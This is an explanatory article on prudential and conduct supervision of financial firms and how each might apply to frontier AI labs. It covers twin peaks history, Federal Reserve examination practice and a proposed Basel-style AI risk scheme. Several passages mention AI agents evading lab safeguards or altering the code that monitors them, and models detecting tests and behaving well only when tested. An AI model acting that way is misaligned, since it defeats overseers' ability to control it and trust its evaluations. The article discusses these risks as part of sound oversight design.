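# Conduct supervision and prudential supervision as models for overseeing AI labs

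## What are prudential supervision and conduct supervision?

Prudential supervision and conduct supervision are the two main ways public officials oversee banks, insurers and other financial firms. Prudential supervision concerns a firm's soundness, meaning its ability to withstand losses and control its risks. Conduct supervision concerns how the firm treats its customers and anyone else its decisions affect. Some countries give both jobs to one authority, while others split them between two. Both approaches developed in finance, but people who want governments to oversee AI labs have recently become interested in them. AI labs are the companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Like a bank, an AI lab can harm the people who use its products, and it can also fail in ways that hurt people who never dealt with it.

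### What makes oversight "supervision"

Supervision here means oversight by officials who can see a firm's non-public information and have discretion over how to act on it. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, traces both elements to the oversight of banks. A bank supervisor can read internal documents, question staff at any level, sit in on meetings and look at a new product before it goes on sale, even without suspecting any wrongdoing. The supervisor then decides how to respond, and might raise a concern privately with management, delay the product or refer the matter for formal punishment. Very often the supervisor issues a supervisory finding, which is a written demand that the firm correct a weakness but carries no penalty. Most findings come from examinations, which are planned reviews of a firm's records, systems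 and staff.

Access and discretion are hard to separate. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that an official who may ask for almost anything has to choose what to ask for, so wide access already involves judgement. Officials with access but no power to act would be unable to intervene in a disaster, even if they fully understood it.

Supervision differs from rule-making and enforcement. A rule-maker decides in advance what every firm must do, such as how much capital a bank must hold against a mortgage. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A supervisor looks at one particular bank and may conclude that its mortgages are worse than the rule assumes. Enforcement starts from a suspected breach and aims at a penalty, though a supervisor's findings can start an enforcement case. A single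 agency often holds all three powers, which is probably why people confuse them.

Private audit is easier to confuse with supervision, because an external auditor, whom the firm hires, may read many of the same documents as a supervisor. But the auditor cannot order the firm to change anything. A constant flow of data is not supervision either. The LessWrong essay gives the example of FINRA, a private self-regulatory body that receives automated reports of every transaction in US securities markets and scans them by algorithm for signs of manipulation. The scanning only works because the data arrive in a standard format, which leaves out most of what a supervisor might learn by asking awkward questions.

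Discretion has a price, as Wills concedes. Officials may use it arbitrarily, and a firm may not know beforehand what will satisfy them.

### One bank, two kinds of failure

In the lecture *Clinical supervision*, Woods (2026) says that prudential supervisors usually have the task of ensuring "the safety and soundness of banks". Conduct supervisors may visit the same bank in the same week, but they look at how it treats its customers.

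| | Prudential supervision | Conduct supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Depositors, other creditors and the wider financial system | Customers and others whom the firm's decisions affect |
| What it examines | Capital, ready cash, risk controls, management, business strategy | Sales practices, advice, complaints, individual customers' cases |
| What counts as failure | The firm cannot absorb its losses, or its collapse spreads | People suffer from unfair treatment, even if the firm thrives |
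| What remedy follows | More capital, tighter controls, a change of strategy, at worst an orderly closure | Redress (compensation or correction for those harmed), changed practices, penalties |

A bank that lends to households might have ample capital and cash while its sales staff earn commission by adding to each loan an insurance policy on which many borrowers could never claim. The accounts would look normal, and the mis-selling might even make the bank look stronger, because profits add to capital. A prudential supervisor could examine the bank for years and report that it was healthy. A conduct supervisor who read some files on individual loans and asked whether the policy suited the borrower would have a fair chance of detecting the mis-selling.

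Now suppose the same bank sells only suitable loans, explains them plainly and answers every complaint within days, but funds its thirty-year mortgages with money it borrows for three months at a time. Customers have no cause for complaint until its lenders decline to renew. Checking individual loan files would not reveal the weakness, because it lies in how the bank funds its loans.

Britain has had large examples of both. Firms there sold about eight million personal pensions between 1988 and 1995. By 1993 it had emerged that salespeople on commission had persuaded many teachers, nurses and former coal-industry employees to leave employers' schemes, which promised a set pension, for personal plans that did not. According to Taylor's *The Road from "Twin Peaks" – and the Way Back* (2009), a report for the investor-protection authority of the day suggested that firms had mis-sold as many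 as 1.5 million pensions, at a cost of about £4 billion in compensation. How much each person had lost, or whether they had lost at all, depended on assumptions about investment returns, which received little attention in the political row. The scandal was about the advice customers received, not whether the insurers could pay their debts.

Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, was the opposite case. Depositors ran on it in September 2007. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) was responsible for both its conduct and its prudential supervision. FSA staff had contacted the bank many times about an initiative called "treating customers fairly", but had put it in a prudential category that called for only one major meeting every three years. Taylor infers that the two jobs overlap less than the FSA's defenders had said, because all that attention to customers turned up no sign that the bank's strategy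 was dangerous. One bank cannot prove a general rule, but this case shows that a bank with a clean conduct record can still be unsound.

The two still overlap when misconduct is large enough. Compensation of £4 billion is a loss like any other, and enough mis-selling can make the seller fail. *Twin Peaks* (Schmulow, 2016) traces the global financial crisis to the abuse of borrowers and investors in US subprime mortgages, which went to people with weak credit records. Losses of that kind fall under macroprudential supervision, the part of prudential supervision that deals with risks that build up or spread across many firms. It had little prominence when Britain designed the FSA in 1997. Officials then thought about soundness one firm at a time, and they learned from the crisis that a financial system can be unstable even when each firm in it looks sound.

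The bank example applies fairly well to an AI lab. A lab could keep tight control of its most dangerous models while its chatbot gives out bad medical advice, or it could run its consumer product scrupulously while a model it hasn't released evades the lab's safeguards. The analogy is weaker on what counts as failure. A bank has clearly failed if it cannot pay its debts, but nobody has an equally clear test for a lab.

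### Why reformers wanted to separate the two jobs

The idea of giving prudential and conduct supervision separate authorities comes from Michael Taylor, a British specialist in financial regulation. He set it out in "Twin Peaks", a 1995 pamphlet published by a London think tank, the Centre for the Study of Financial Innovation. At the time, Britain mostly divided oversight by type of firm. The Bank of England supervised banks, a government department monitored insurers' solvency, and self-regulating industry bodies policed sales practices and oversaw the soundness of brokers and fund managers. But financial groups increasingly spanned these categories. By the end of the decade, eight groups, including HSBC, were permitted to operate in all five main lines of financial business, and another 13 in four.

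Taylor proposed dividing financial supervision by purpose. A Financial Stability Commission would protect the stability of the financial system, mainly by supervising the soundness of firms, and a Consumer Protection Commission would make sure that firms dealt fairly and openly with retail customers. Both would cover banks, insurers and securities firms. Two years later, he presented the same plan to compliance specialists in *Redrawing the regulatory map* (Taylor, 1997). "Twin peaks" has since become the name for any system in which one authority supervises soundness and another supervises conduct.

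The blurring of lines between industries prompted the plan, but one big regulator would have dealt with that just as well. The case for having two rested on how officials behave when they do both prudential and conduct supervision.

Part of that case is that the two kinds of regulator have different cultures. *The Genealogy and Topography of Twin Peaks* reports that conduct regulators tend to employ lawyers, who prescribe and act after the event, while prudential regulators tend to employ economists, who prefer to guide firms and act beforehand. In 2009, a House of Lords committee expected one of these outlooks to dominate any merged body and weaken the other half of it. Dutch reformers had similarly become convinced, according to Kremers and Schoenmaker (2010), that the two objectives called for different skills, a different public profile and separate responsibility for decisions. These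 claims are plausible, and several countries acted on them, but the evidence for them is the testimony of people who had run, studied or questioned such agencies, not measurement.

The two goals can also conflict in a single decision. Accountancy Age's report on Taylor's follow-up pamphlet describes an investor who wants money back from a struggling bank and cares little whether the bank survives, although its collapse might endanger the whole system. A British parliamentary committee, quoted by Godwin and Schmulow, later described the reverse conflict, in which keeping a bank open can serve consumers and closing it can serve stability. So neither goal always supports keeping a bank open. In both examples, if a single agency is responsible for both goals, an official has to trade one against the other in private.

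Another fear is that one goal will crowd out the other. Taylor predicted in a 1995 pamphlet that consumer protection would win in a single agency. The Lords committee later explained why it might. Conduct work is politically sensitive and its results are easy to measure, whereas prudential work is done in private and its successes are hard to see, so an agency with both jobs will sensibly favour conduct until a crisis arrives. The FSA admitted in its review of Northern Rock that some fundamentals of prudential work "have been squeezed out", and its chairman, Adair Turner, conceded that the balance now looked biased towards conduct. These admissions are stronger evidence than Taylor's own verdict, since he had a proposal to vindicate. But they concern only one agency, which a government had set up after a consumer scandal.

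The mechanism could well carry over to AI. People harmed by a chatbot can complain, sue or go to a newspaper, but a safeguard inside a lab may fail without anyone outside knowing. Whether this calls for two supervisory bodies is a separate question. The FSA official Clive Briault raised the serious objection that both jobs lead supervisors to the same managers and internal controls.

### How twin peaks spread

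Britain initially rejected separate prudential and conduct regulators, though it later adopted them. In May 1997 a new Labour government announced a single regulator, and nine existing bodies eventually merged into the Financial Services Authority (FSA). Taylor attributes the choice largely to the parliamentary timetable. The Treasury had wanted two major bills but got room for only one, and a bill to make the Bank of England independent could also remove its responsibility for supervising banks. Ministers and the FSA gave their reasons for a single regulator after the decision had been made.

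Australia was the first country to adopt this model, in 1998, on the advice of the Wallis Inquiry into its financial system. It gave prudential supervision to the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority and conduct supervision to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, both separate from the central bank. The Netherlands followed in 2004, but put prudential supervision inside its central bank, which absorbed most of the old insurance and pensions supervisor. Its securities regulator became a conduct authority, the AFM. The UK broke up the FSA under an Act of 2012. Since April 2013, the Prudential Regulation Authority has supervised the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority has supervised conduct. The Prudential Regulation Authority began as a subsidiary of the Bank of England, and legislation in 2016 made it part of the Bank itself. It can block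 the Financial Conduct Authority from taking a step that would threaten financial stability, so the two regulators are not quite equal. In the United States, the Treasury proposed in March 2008 to replace many federal and state regulators with three, responsible for prudential supervision, consumer protection and market stability (Pellerin, Walter and Wescott 2009). Congress made a more limited change. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and gave it consumer supervision of banks with more than $10 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve and the other banking agencies kept prudential supervision of those banks, and kept both prudential and consumer supervision of smaller ones.

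Belgium, New Zealand and South Africa have also adopted versions of twin peaks, and Margulies's *Financial regulators* describes Jamaica as moving the same way. But wide adoption is weak evidence that the model works. Australia and the Netherlands both had twin peaks during the 2008 crisis, yet Australia came through it well and the Netherlands badly. Schmulow leaves open how much of Australia's result was due to luck and good fiscal policy. Taylor himself acknowledged, in slides on the lessons of the crisis, that structures do not prevent financial crises and that an agency's mandate, powers, resources and independence arguably matter more.

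### Why writers on AI policy turned to supervision

For AI, the appeal of supervision lies more in access and discretion, the two elements of its definition, than in the number of agencies. Governments know much less about frontier models than the labs do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and proposed registration and reporting requirements so that regulators could see what developers were doing. A lab may also know of a new capability, and use it internally, well before it tells the public, and officials with a right to non-public information could find out sooner.

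The other difficulty is the speed of AI progress. A contributor to the 2023 paper wrote for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that capabilities were growing faster than government could make and carry out policy. A rule that fits this year's models may not suit next year's, but a supervisor with discretion can change the questions without waiting for a new rule. Wills bases his case for supervising AI labs on both difficulties, and he notes that governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where firms also know more than the state.

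Supervisors in finance and nuclear power can use widely accepted measures of risk, such as a bank's "value at risk" (an estimate of how much it could lose in a bad spell) or the expected frequency of damage to a reactor's core. AI has no such measure, which *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* treats as one more reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules. That seems right, but outsiders will also struggle to check a supervisor's judgement without an agreed number to compare it with. Wills's full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore argues that governments should supervise only where no other kind of regulation can do the job, where the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and where supervision could actually achieve the goal. The last condition is an empirical question, and most of the evidence on it comes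 from banks.

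## How does prudential supervision work, and what would it examine at an AI lab?

Prudential supervisors of a large bank work through a yearly cycle. They decide which of the bank's risks matter most, monitor the bank all year, examine a few subjects closely, demand corrections and finally give the bank a rating. Nearly all of this is confidential. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes the process from inside the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, using its internal records of staff time and supervisory findings. Most of the figures are from 2014, and the Federal Reserve has reorganised since. In October 2026, it set out plans to regroup bank supervision into five regions (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). The figures are still a good guide to how much work close supervision takes.

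### A year at a large bank

Supervisors start the year with a plan, which the bank never sees. The senior officer responsible for the bank lists its main risks and proposes which to examine in depth. For the very largest firms, a committee of officials from across the Federal Reserve then sets the final priorities. Staff often don't have time to examine everything worth examining, so the plan also determines what they will leave out.

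In 2014 the teams for these firms had between 8 and 21 full-time staff, with an average of 12. They also had an average of nine specialists in particular risks, such as credit or liquidity (a bank's ability to make payments when they fall due). Each team member has counterparts inside the bank. The senior officer meets the chief executive and the directors, while financial analysts meet the chief financial officer. Before 2011 the risk specialists moved from bank to bank, one project at a time. The New York Fed then began assigning many of them to one bank each, because it had concluded from the financial crisis that supervisors needed to understand how a bank made its money as well as how it controlled its risks.

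Much of the work is routine monitoring. The team receives daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. Reports written for the bank's own managers and directors are especially useful because they show what they knew when they made a decision. Nobody could study all of these reports closely, so staff mainly look for changes. In meetings they ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often ask several people the same question, because conflicting answers can point to a problem.

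Suppose the monthly figures show that a bank's lending on office buildings has doubled. Supervisors can look into it informally, through extra meetings and data requests, or open an examination. They begin an examination by sending the bank a letter to request information and writing an internal memo that sets out the questions and tests. Examiners might then review individual loans to check whether staff followed the bank's policy, or compare that policy with other banks' practice. They write up their conclusions, present them to the bank at a closing meeting and send a formal report. Supervisors often prefer the informal route, which is quicker and easier to adjust.

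In a horizontal review, supervisors examine the same question at several banks at once. The Federal Reserve's annual capital review covered 33 firms in 2016. Supervisors judged whether each firm had enough capital and planned for it competently, and they could restrict a firm's dividends if they objected to its plan. Comparing banks might reveal problems that a team watching only one bank would struggle to see, such as one bank's office loans being much riskier than its rivals' or all the banks having made the same bet.

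According to the New York Fed, staff working on the largest firms in 2014 spent about 60% of their time on routine monitoring and miscellaneous tasks. They spent 16% on horizontal work, which covers several firms at once, 13% on examinations of single firms and 11% on informal investigations. Supervisors treat smaller banks more simply, with a full examination at fixed intervals. In September 2026 the US agencies made more of these banks eligible for an 18-month interval, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026).

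### Findings, escalation and ratings

Bank supervisors in the United States issue two grades of findings, "matters requiring attention" and the more urgent "matters requiring immediate attention", each with a deadline. The bank typically writes a plan to fix the problem, and supervisors later check that the fix is complete and will last. If the bank does too little, they can escalate to a confidential agreement, a public order, a fine, limits on growth or the forced sale of part of the business. They can skip the early steps if the problem is serious enough.

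They rarely go that far. Between January 2011 and November 2014, Eisenbach and colleagues counted about 1,500 findings at the largest firms under New York's supervision, and only about 40 stronger measures. Banks took 1.4 years on average to resolve the ordinary findings they closed, and about half of the ordinary findings were still open when the count ended. That pace may be tolerable for a bank's loan-approval procedures, but an AI lab could easily have replaced the model that prompted the finding by then.

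At the end of the cycle supervisors turn the year's work into a rating. Each US bank gets a CAMELS rating, named after its six components: capital, asset quality (how sound its loans and investments are), management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Supervisors score each component from 1, the best, to 5, and add an overall score. Large holding companies, the parent firms that own banks, get a separate rating. A poor CAMELS score has practical consequences. The bank pays more for deposit insurance and needs official approval to change its directors or senior managers, according to the Harvard law professor Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*

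US agencies are moving to reduce the role of judgements about management and process in bank ratings. In May 2026 the FFIEC, the council that coordinates the agencies' examination standards, proposed to narrow the management component and give it less influence over the overall score (Debevoise, *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean*, 2026). The final version, announced on 4 December, keeps all six components but ties them more closely to factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition (FFIEC, 2026). The agencies still have to adopt it.

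Two of the agencies, the OCC (which supervises national banks) and the FDIC, had already made a similar change to how they handle findings. Their joint rule, which took effect on 2 November, directs examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation (OCC, 2026). Under the rule, a practice generally counts as unsafe or unsound only if it departs from accepted standards of prudence and has caused, or is likely to cause, material financial harm (Orrick, *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention*, 2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance (Crowell, *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"*, 2026).

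Supporters of the CAMELS change call it overdue. Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) summarises letters from critics, who object that the change could replace examiners' forward-looking judgement with a lagging indicator, since weak controls may take years to show up in a bank's accounts. This objection is stronger for AI labs, because a lab's first material loss from poor control of a model might be the accident that supervision was supposed to prevent.

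Ratings also depend on the criteria used. About 80% of US banks with more than $100 billion in assets counted as well managed in the Federal Reserve's mid-2026 report, a much larger share than in 2024, according to *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026). The Federal Reserve had revised its rating system in the meantime, so the increase is weak evidence that the banks themselves improved.

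### Why banks need supervisors as well as rules

Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, explains why officials should sit in on banks' meetings when banks already have to obey detailed rules on capital and liquidity, starting with a problem of measurement. A bank regulator cannot observe a bank's risk of failure the way an environmental regulator can measure what a factory puts into the air, so it could never enforce a rule that limited the risk to, say, 1%. Bank rules therefore use surrogate measures, such as capital ratios, which regulators can observe and expect to move with the risk.

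A bank can satisfy the surrogate measure while becoming riskier. Under the first international capital rules, a bank needed no capital for a committed credit line, which is a promise to lend to a customer on request, if the line lasted up to a year. Longer lines needed capital because they carried a 50% risk weight. Banks therefore wrote many lines that lasted just under a year. This complied with the rule, but regulators had presumably set the requirement at zero expecting a mix of lines, many of them much shorter and safer. After the 2008 crisis, regulators imposed charges on all committed lines. Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer formally "uncommitted" lines with an informal assurance that they will honour them. These lines do not appear in banks' reports to regulators, so only someone inside a bank is likely to notice them.

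A bank can also undermine a rule without meaning to. If its staff do a poor job of checking whether mortgage borrowers can repay, the required capital has to cover more risk than the rule assumes. Outsiders cannot see how good the checks were, and borrowers with bad loans may keep up their payments until a recession. A bank can also move money into a new kind of lending much faster than a manufacturer could build a new factory. Silicon Valley Bank and the two other sizeable US banks that failed in spring 2023 had mostly complied with the rules that applied to them.

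Tarullo concludes that supervisors should keep banks about as safe as the rules were meant to make them. The rules reflect a public decision about how much risk to accept in return for more lending, so supervisors should catch practices that defeat the rules but should not quietly raise the requirements.

The argument about surrogate measures applies well to AI. Because there is no agreed measure of AI risk, a regulator would have to use a surrogate, such as the computing power used to train a model or the model's score on tests for dangerous abilities. A lab could comply while the risk grew by training a model just below the computing threshold, or by running the tests without the extra tools that its own researchers give the model every day.

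The limit on bank supervisors would be hard to apply to AI. Bank supervisors can ask what level of safety the capital rules were meant to produce, but AI has no similarly developed rules for a supervisor to protect. Tarullo notes that American bank supervisors were in roughly this position in the 1960s, when their decisions about individual banks effectively determined how much risk society would bear. An AI supervisor would start with the same power, so legislators have good reason to state what level of risk they will accept and not leave that decision entirely to examiners.

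### The same year at an AI lab

At an AI lab, "soundness" could mean the lab's control over its models, including their security and how its own staff use them, or it could mean the lab's ability to pay its bills. People's fears about AI have more to do with control, so a prudential supervisor would probably spend most of its time on that.

At a lab where an unreleased model writes and tests much of the code for the next one, the supervisor's plan might rank three dangers highest: that someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), that the model gets around the lab's safeguards, and that an employee misuses it. In place of credit specialists, the team would need security engineers and people who can test models for dangerous abilities. It would also need someone who follows the lab's business strategy, a need the New York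 Fed discovered after 2008. For example, a lab that has staked its next year on automating research will come under pressure to give its models wider permissions.

The regular reports could cover how many AI agents are running inside the lab, what they are allowed to change, how many alerts the monitoring system raised and how long staff took to deal with them. Memos to the lab's directors would be as useful to the supervisor as memos to a bank's directors. If the lab decided to give its agents access to a sensitive system, the supervisor could ask both the head of research and the engineer who maintains the monitoring system how they became comfortable with it.

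Suppose the reports show that agent activity has tripled while the number of people reviewing alerts has stayed the same. Examiners could check a selection of agent runs for bad behaviour that the monitoring missed, or plant some and see whether anyone notices. In a horizontal review, the supervisor could ask every lab whether its internal agents can alter the code that monitors them. If a lab's agents can, the supervisor might issue a finding that gives the lab two weeks to remove that permission. If the lab did not, the supervisor could escalate by suspending the agents' access to the system.

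Federal Reserve supervisors mostly check that a bank has good processes for managing risk, and they leave the managing to the bank. This makes sense when people broadly know what a good process looks like, as they do for lending after many decades of losses. But nobody yet knows which safeguards will hold against a more capable AI model, so a lab might follow a thorough, well-documented process that doesn't work. Its supervisors would have to test the models and safeguards directly much more often than bank supervisors question individual loans.

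### What powers and staff this would take

Wills proposes a law that would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Developers would report regularly on their activities, safety measures and test results, and supervisors could ask for more information. Wills expects that supervisors could at first mostly help good safety practices spread from one lab to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, order changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They could also space out releases to give institutions that public safety depends on time to adapt.

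The middle steps on that ladder are important. When Congress created a federal bank supervisor in the 1860s, it gave the supervisor little power beyond closing banks that broke the law. Tarullo writes that the supervisor sometimes let modest breaches pass because closing a bank would have cut off credit to its borrowers. In 1966 Congress added the power to order a bank to stop unsafe practices, and in 1978 it added the power to impose fines. If revoking a licence were an AI supervisor's only power, a lab could reasonably bet that the supervisor would never use it.

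The most intensive version of Wills's idea is dedicated continuous supervision, in which a team works on only one firm and gathers information all year. It exists in full mainly in banking and in nuclear power, where US plants have resident inspectors. There are three arguments for extending it to AI. First, a firm can prepare more easily for an inspection it knows is coming than for questions that may arrive at any time. Second, labs are complicated and poorly understood, so a newcomer would take months to learn enough to ask good questions. Third, conditions can change quickly between inspections. The labs' own safety tests tend to cluster around the release of a new model, although some of the most serious dangers could arise earlier, while staff are using the model internally.

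Such supervision is expensive, so governments reserve it for a small number of firms whose failure would do great damage. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier of AI. Five labs would need about 105 supervisors if each lab's team, including risk specialists, were the size of the average New York team in 2014. That is a modest number, but the supervisors would need skills for which labs pay far more than governments do. Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making authority will attract some people with those skills. Supervision can also lose political support. Tarullo cites an October 2025 report that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervisory staff by 30%.

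Dedicated teams have weaknesses. They depend heavily on material that the firm has gathered and summarised, and employees who want to hide something can discuss it in person. People who spend years with one firm may start to share its views, so the Federal Reserve rotates its senior officers at least every five years. Wills adds that a supervisor holding labs' secrets would become a target for hackers. Supervisors would therefore do best to inspect model weights on the lab's premises and never take copies away. Most other evidence at a lab is digital, so they would have little need for a permanent desk there. In the decade before 2014, the New York Fed's teams for the largest firms spent about 90% of their hours at the banks they supervised. In 2014 they spent only 55% there and were moving out altogether, partly to protect their independence.

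### The lab's own finances

A lab's ability to pay its bills matters less to the public than a bank's. When a bank fails, depositors may lose savings and other banks may fail with it. The direct losers from a lab's failure would mostly be investors, lenders and staff, whom a safety supervisor has no obvious reason to protect. The better reason to examine a lab's accounts is that financial trouble could weaken the lab's control over its models.

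Bank supervisors run stress tests to see whether a bank's capital would survive a severe recession. An AI supervisor could do the same with a lab's real figures. For example, a hypothetical lab has $20 billion in cash and $30 billion in yearly revenue. It has promised to pay $35 billion a year for computing power, and it spends $5 billion on everything else. It is losing $10 billion a year, so its cash will last two years. If revenue fell by a third, the cash would last one year. The lab cannot easily escape its computing contracts, so managers who needed savings would look first at the remaining $5 billion, which includes the salaries of safety and security staff. They would also have a strong motive to release the next model before testing was complete. Debt would make both pressures worse, since lenders expect payment on fixed dates.

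A prudential supervisor would also examine how a lab would close if it ran out of money. Large banks have to write plans for their own orderly closure, known as living wills, and the Federal Reserve reviews the largest firms' plans every year. The hardest part of a lab's plan would be the model weights. They might be the most valuable thing the lab owns, so creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder, while the safest course could be to delete them or to sell only to a buyer with strong security. Staff would also have to guard the weights and monitor any models that customers were still using, during months when the best employees had strong reasons to leave. A supervisor could require the lab to set aside enough money to pay staff for this work until the closure was complete. It could also require the lab to agree with lenders in advance on who may buy the weights.

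This argument relies on an analogy with banks, not on evidence of how frontier labs behave when money is short. It supports a reserve for safe closure and regular reviews of the lab's commitments, but not bank-style capital rules, which are mainly meant to ensure that a bank can absorb losses that would otherwise fall on depositors or spread through the financial system.

### A capital ratio for AI risk?

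A lab's control over its models is harder to measure than its cash and debts. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes measures for it based on Basel III, the international bank standards that regulators agreed on after the 2008 financial crisis. Basel III requires a bank with riskier assets to hold more capital. Mehta would require a lab with riskier models to accept larger "safety buffers", such as tighter isolation from networks, more testing and more independent audits. The scheme covers models that labs use internally, because these are often the most capable and least regulated versions.

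Three measures would determine the size of the buffer. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued goals its developers did not intend:

ECAR = C × A × R

Here C is the effective computing power used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A model in a sealed environment would have almost no reach and so an ECAR near zero, which would be misleading if someone later connected the model to other systems. Mehta therefore sets a minimum R for very capable models and recalculates ECAR whenever a model's reach changes.

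Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly experts have attacked the model to find its weaknesses. The formula multiplies each group's hours by a weight for independence from the lab and another for access. The access weight is 1.0 for full access to the model's internals, 0.7 for permission to train it further, 0.4 for a high-capacity outside connection and 0.2 for an ordinary outside connection. The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack, in unfamiliar conditions and on long tasks.

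Some parts of the scheme apply to whole labs or the whole industry. A lab whose failure or compromise would have wide effects would become a "Systemically Important AI Institution" and face stricter requirements, much as the largest banks do. Buffers would tighten across the industry when capabilities were rising quickly and relax when progress slowed. A government coordinator would collect reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches and pass them to specialist groups with prepared responses. It would also look for patterns that no single lab could see, such as a method of defeating safeguards that works at two labs. This is macroprudential supervision in the proper sense. However, Mehta's version of the living will is a plan for shutting down a dangerous model and would not by itself deal with an insolvent lab.

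Mehta gives the example of "Model X", an invented research agent with about 400 users inside a lab. It took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Its autonomy is 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85. Its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25, because it can write to a system that feeds code into the lab's products. Multiplying 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 gives a best estimate for ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But Mehta uses the top of each range, to penalize labs for being vague, and gets 6.4 × 10²⁵. This puts Model X in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵.

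Models in that tier need 1,000 weighted hours of testing. Model X has far fewer:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's own red team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The model's robustness score is 0.62, below the required 0.75, because its behaviour gets worse on long tasks. The lab would have to cut most of the model's outgoing network connections and suspend its access to the code system until an independent audit. The lab could not give the model more users or tools, and would have to arrange an independent evaluation.

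The arithmetic is correct, but the result is sensitive to the inputs. The model falls in the top tier because of uncertainty about reach, whereas Mehta attributes this to the lab's partial disclosure of which tools the model can use. If the lab disclosed everything about the tools, fixing autonomy at 0.70, ECAR would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵, above the top tier's threshold. Fixing reach at 0.15 and leaving autonomy uncertain would lower ECAR to 3.8 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold. The lab in the example would therefore gain nothing by disclosing only the tools.

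The testing result depends on a weight that nobody has calibrated. If the lab's own testers counted for 0.65 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1,008 and the model would pass. At the original weights, the lab could also pass by adding about 1,400 hours of its own testing, without giving access to any more outside testers. To Mehta's credit, the formula requires fewer additional hours if the lab is more open. With full access for the national institute, another 364 hours of the institute's time would be enough.

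The relative scales are a bigger problem. If every lab made its models twice as autonomous in the same year, the most autonomous system would still score 1 and all the others would keep their old values of A, so ECAR would not change. Macroprudential oversight has to catch shared increases in risk like this one, yet Mehta regards the moving scale as suited to it. The index that would tighten buffers across the industry has the same problem because it uses the growth of total ECAR, although Mehta adds test results and benchmark trends that might make up for it. An absolute scale for autonomy would be safer, even if it needed revising every few months.

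Labs would also have reasons to game the numbers, as Mehta recognises. Banks lowered their capital requirements by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models, and regulators responded by barring a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the standard calculation. Mehta suggests standard tables for assigning autonomy and reach, publication of both the lab's figures and the standard ones, and outside audits. These measures would help with ECAR but would do less for the robustness score, because some models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and a model that behaved well only when tested would score highly.

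Mehta states that all the thresholds in the example are illustrative, and the paper contains no experiments. Nobody has checked whether labs or models with worse scores go on to have more accidents. Mehta proposes trial exercises, such as a simulated theft by an insider, but these would measure how quickly people respond and how well they share information. Validating the scores would require a record of real incidents and near misses at several labs, with each model's scores from before the event. Without that record, a supervisor could use the three measures to decide where to look first, but would have little basis for telling a lab that a score of 0.75 was safe enough.

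## How does conduct supervision work, and what would it examine at an AI lab?

Conduct supervisors examine how a firm treated particular people, so they don't need an overall score for how dangerous the firm is. They establish what the firm owed its customers, read a sample of files to see what those customers received, and make the firm remedy any shortfall. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publish their methods in some detail.

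The FCA and the CFPB both still do this work in 2026, but on very different scales. The FCA updated its published approach in March and continues to review firms across whole markets. The CFPB's *Supervision Exam Manual* remains its guide for examiners, with some chapters revised as recently as July. The manual is useful for understanding how a conduct examination works, but it doesn't show how much examining the CFPB now does. The agency planned fewer than 70 examinations for the year, all remote, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB to Slash Examinations, Switch to All-Virtual Reviews* (2026). It had lost almost 40% of its staff by July, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors.

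### From complaints to redress

Neither agency can examine every firm. Under the CFPB's *Supervision and Examination Process* (2017), examiners first gather information from other agencies and public sources, including complaints, past examination reports, news stories and blog posts. Complaints play a large part. According to the CFPB manual's chapter on mistreatment, *Unfair, Deceptive, or Abusive Acts or Practices*, a single serious complaint can justify a closer look, but an absence of complaints does not prove that customers are safe. People who don't know they could have avoided a fee won't complain about it. Examiners therefore also look at refunds and disputed card payments, which may never appear in a firm's complaint records.

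The FCA also looks at how firms make their money. *Our approach to supervision* (2024) explains that the FCA supervises most firms in groups that share a business model, and may give a dedicated team to the firms that could do the most harm. A business model that puts staff under heavy pressure to perform, for example, may lead to aggressive selling, which a supervisor can look for before anyone complains.

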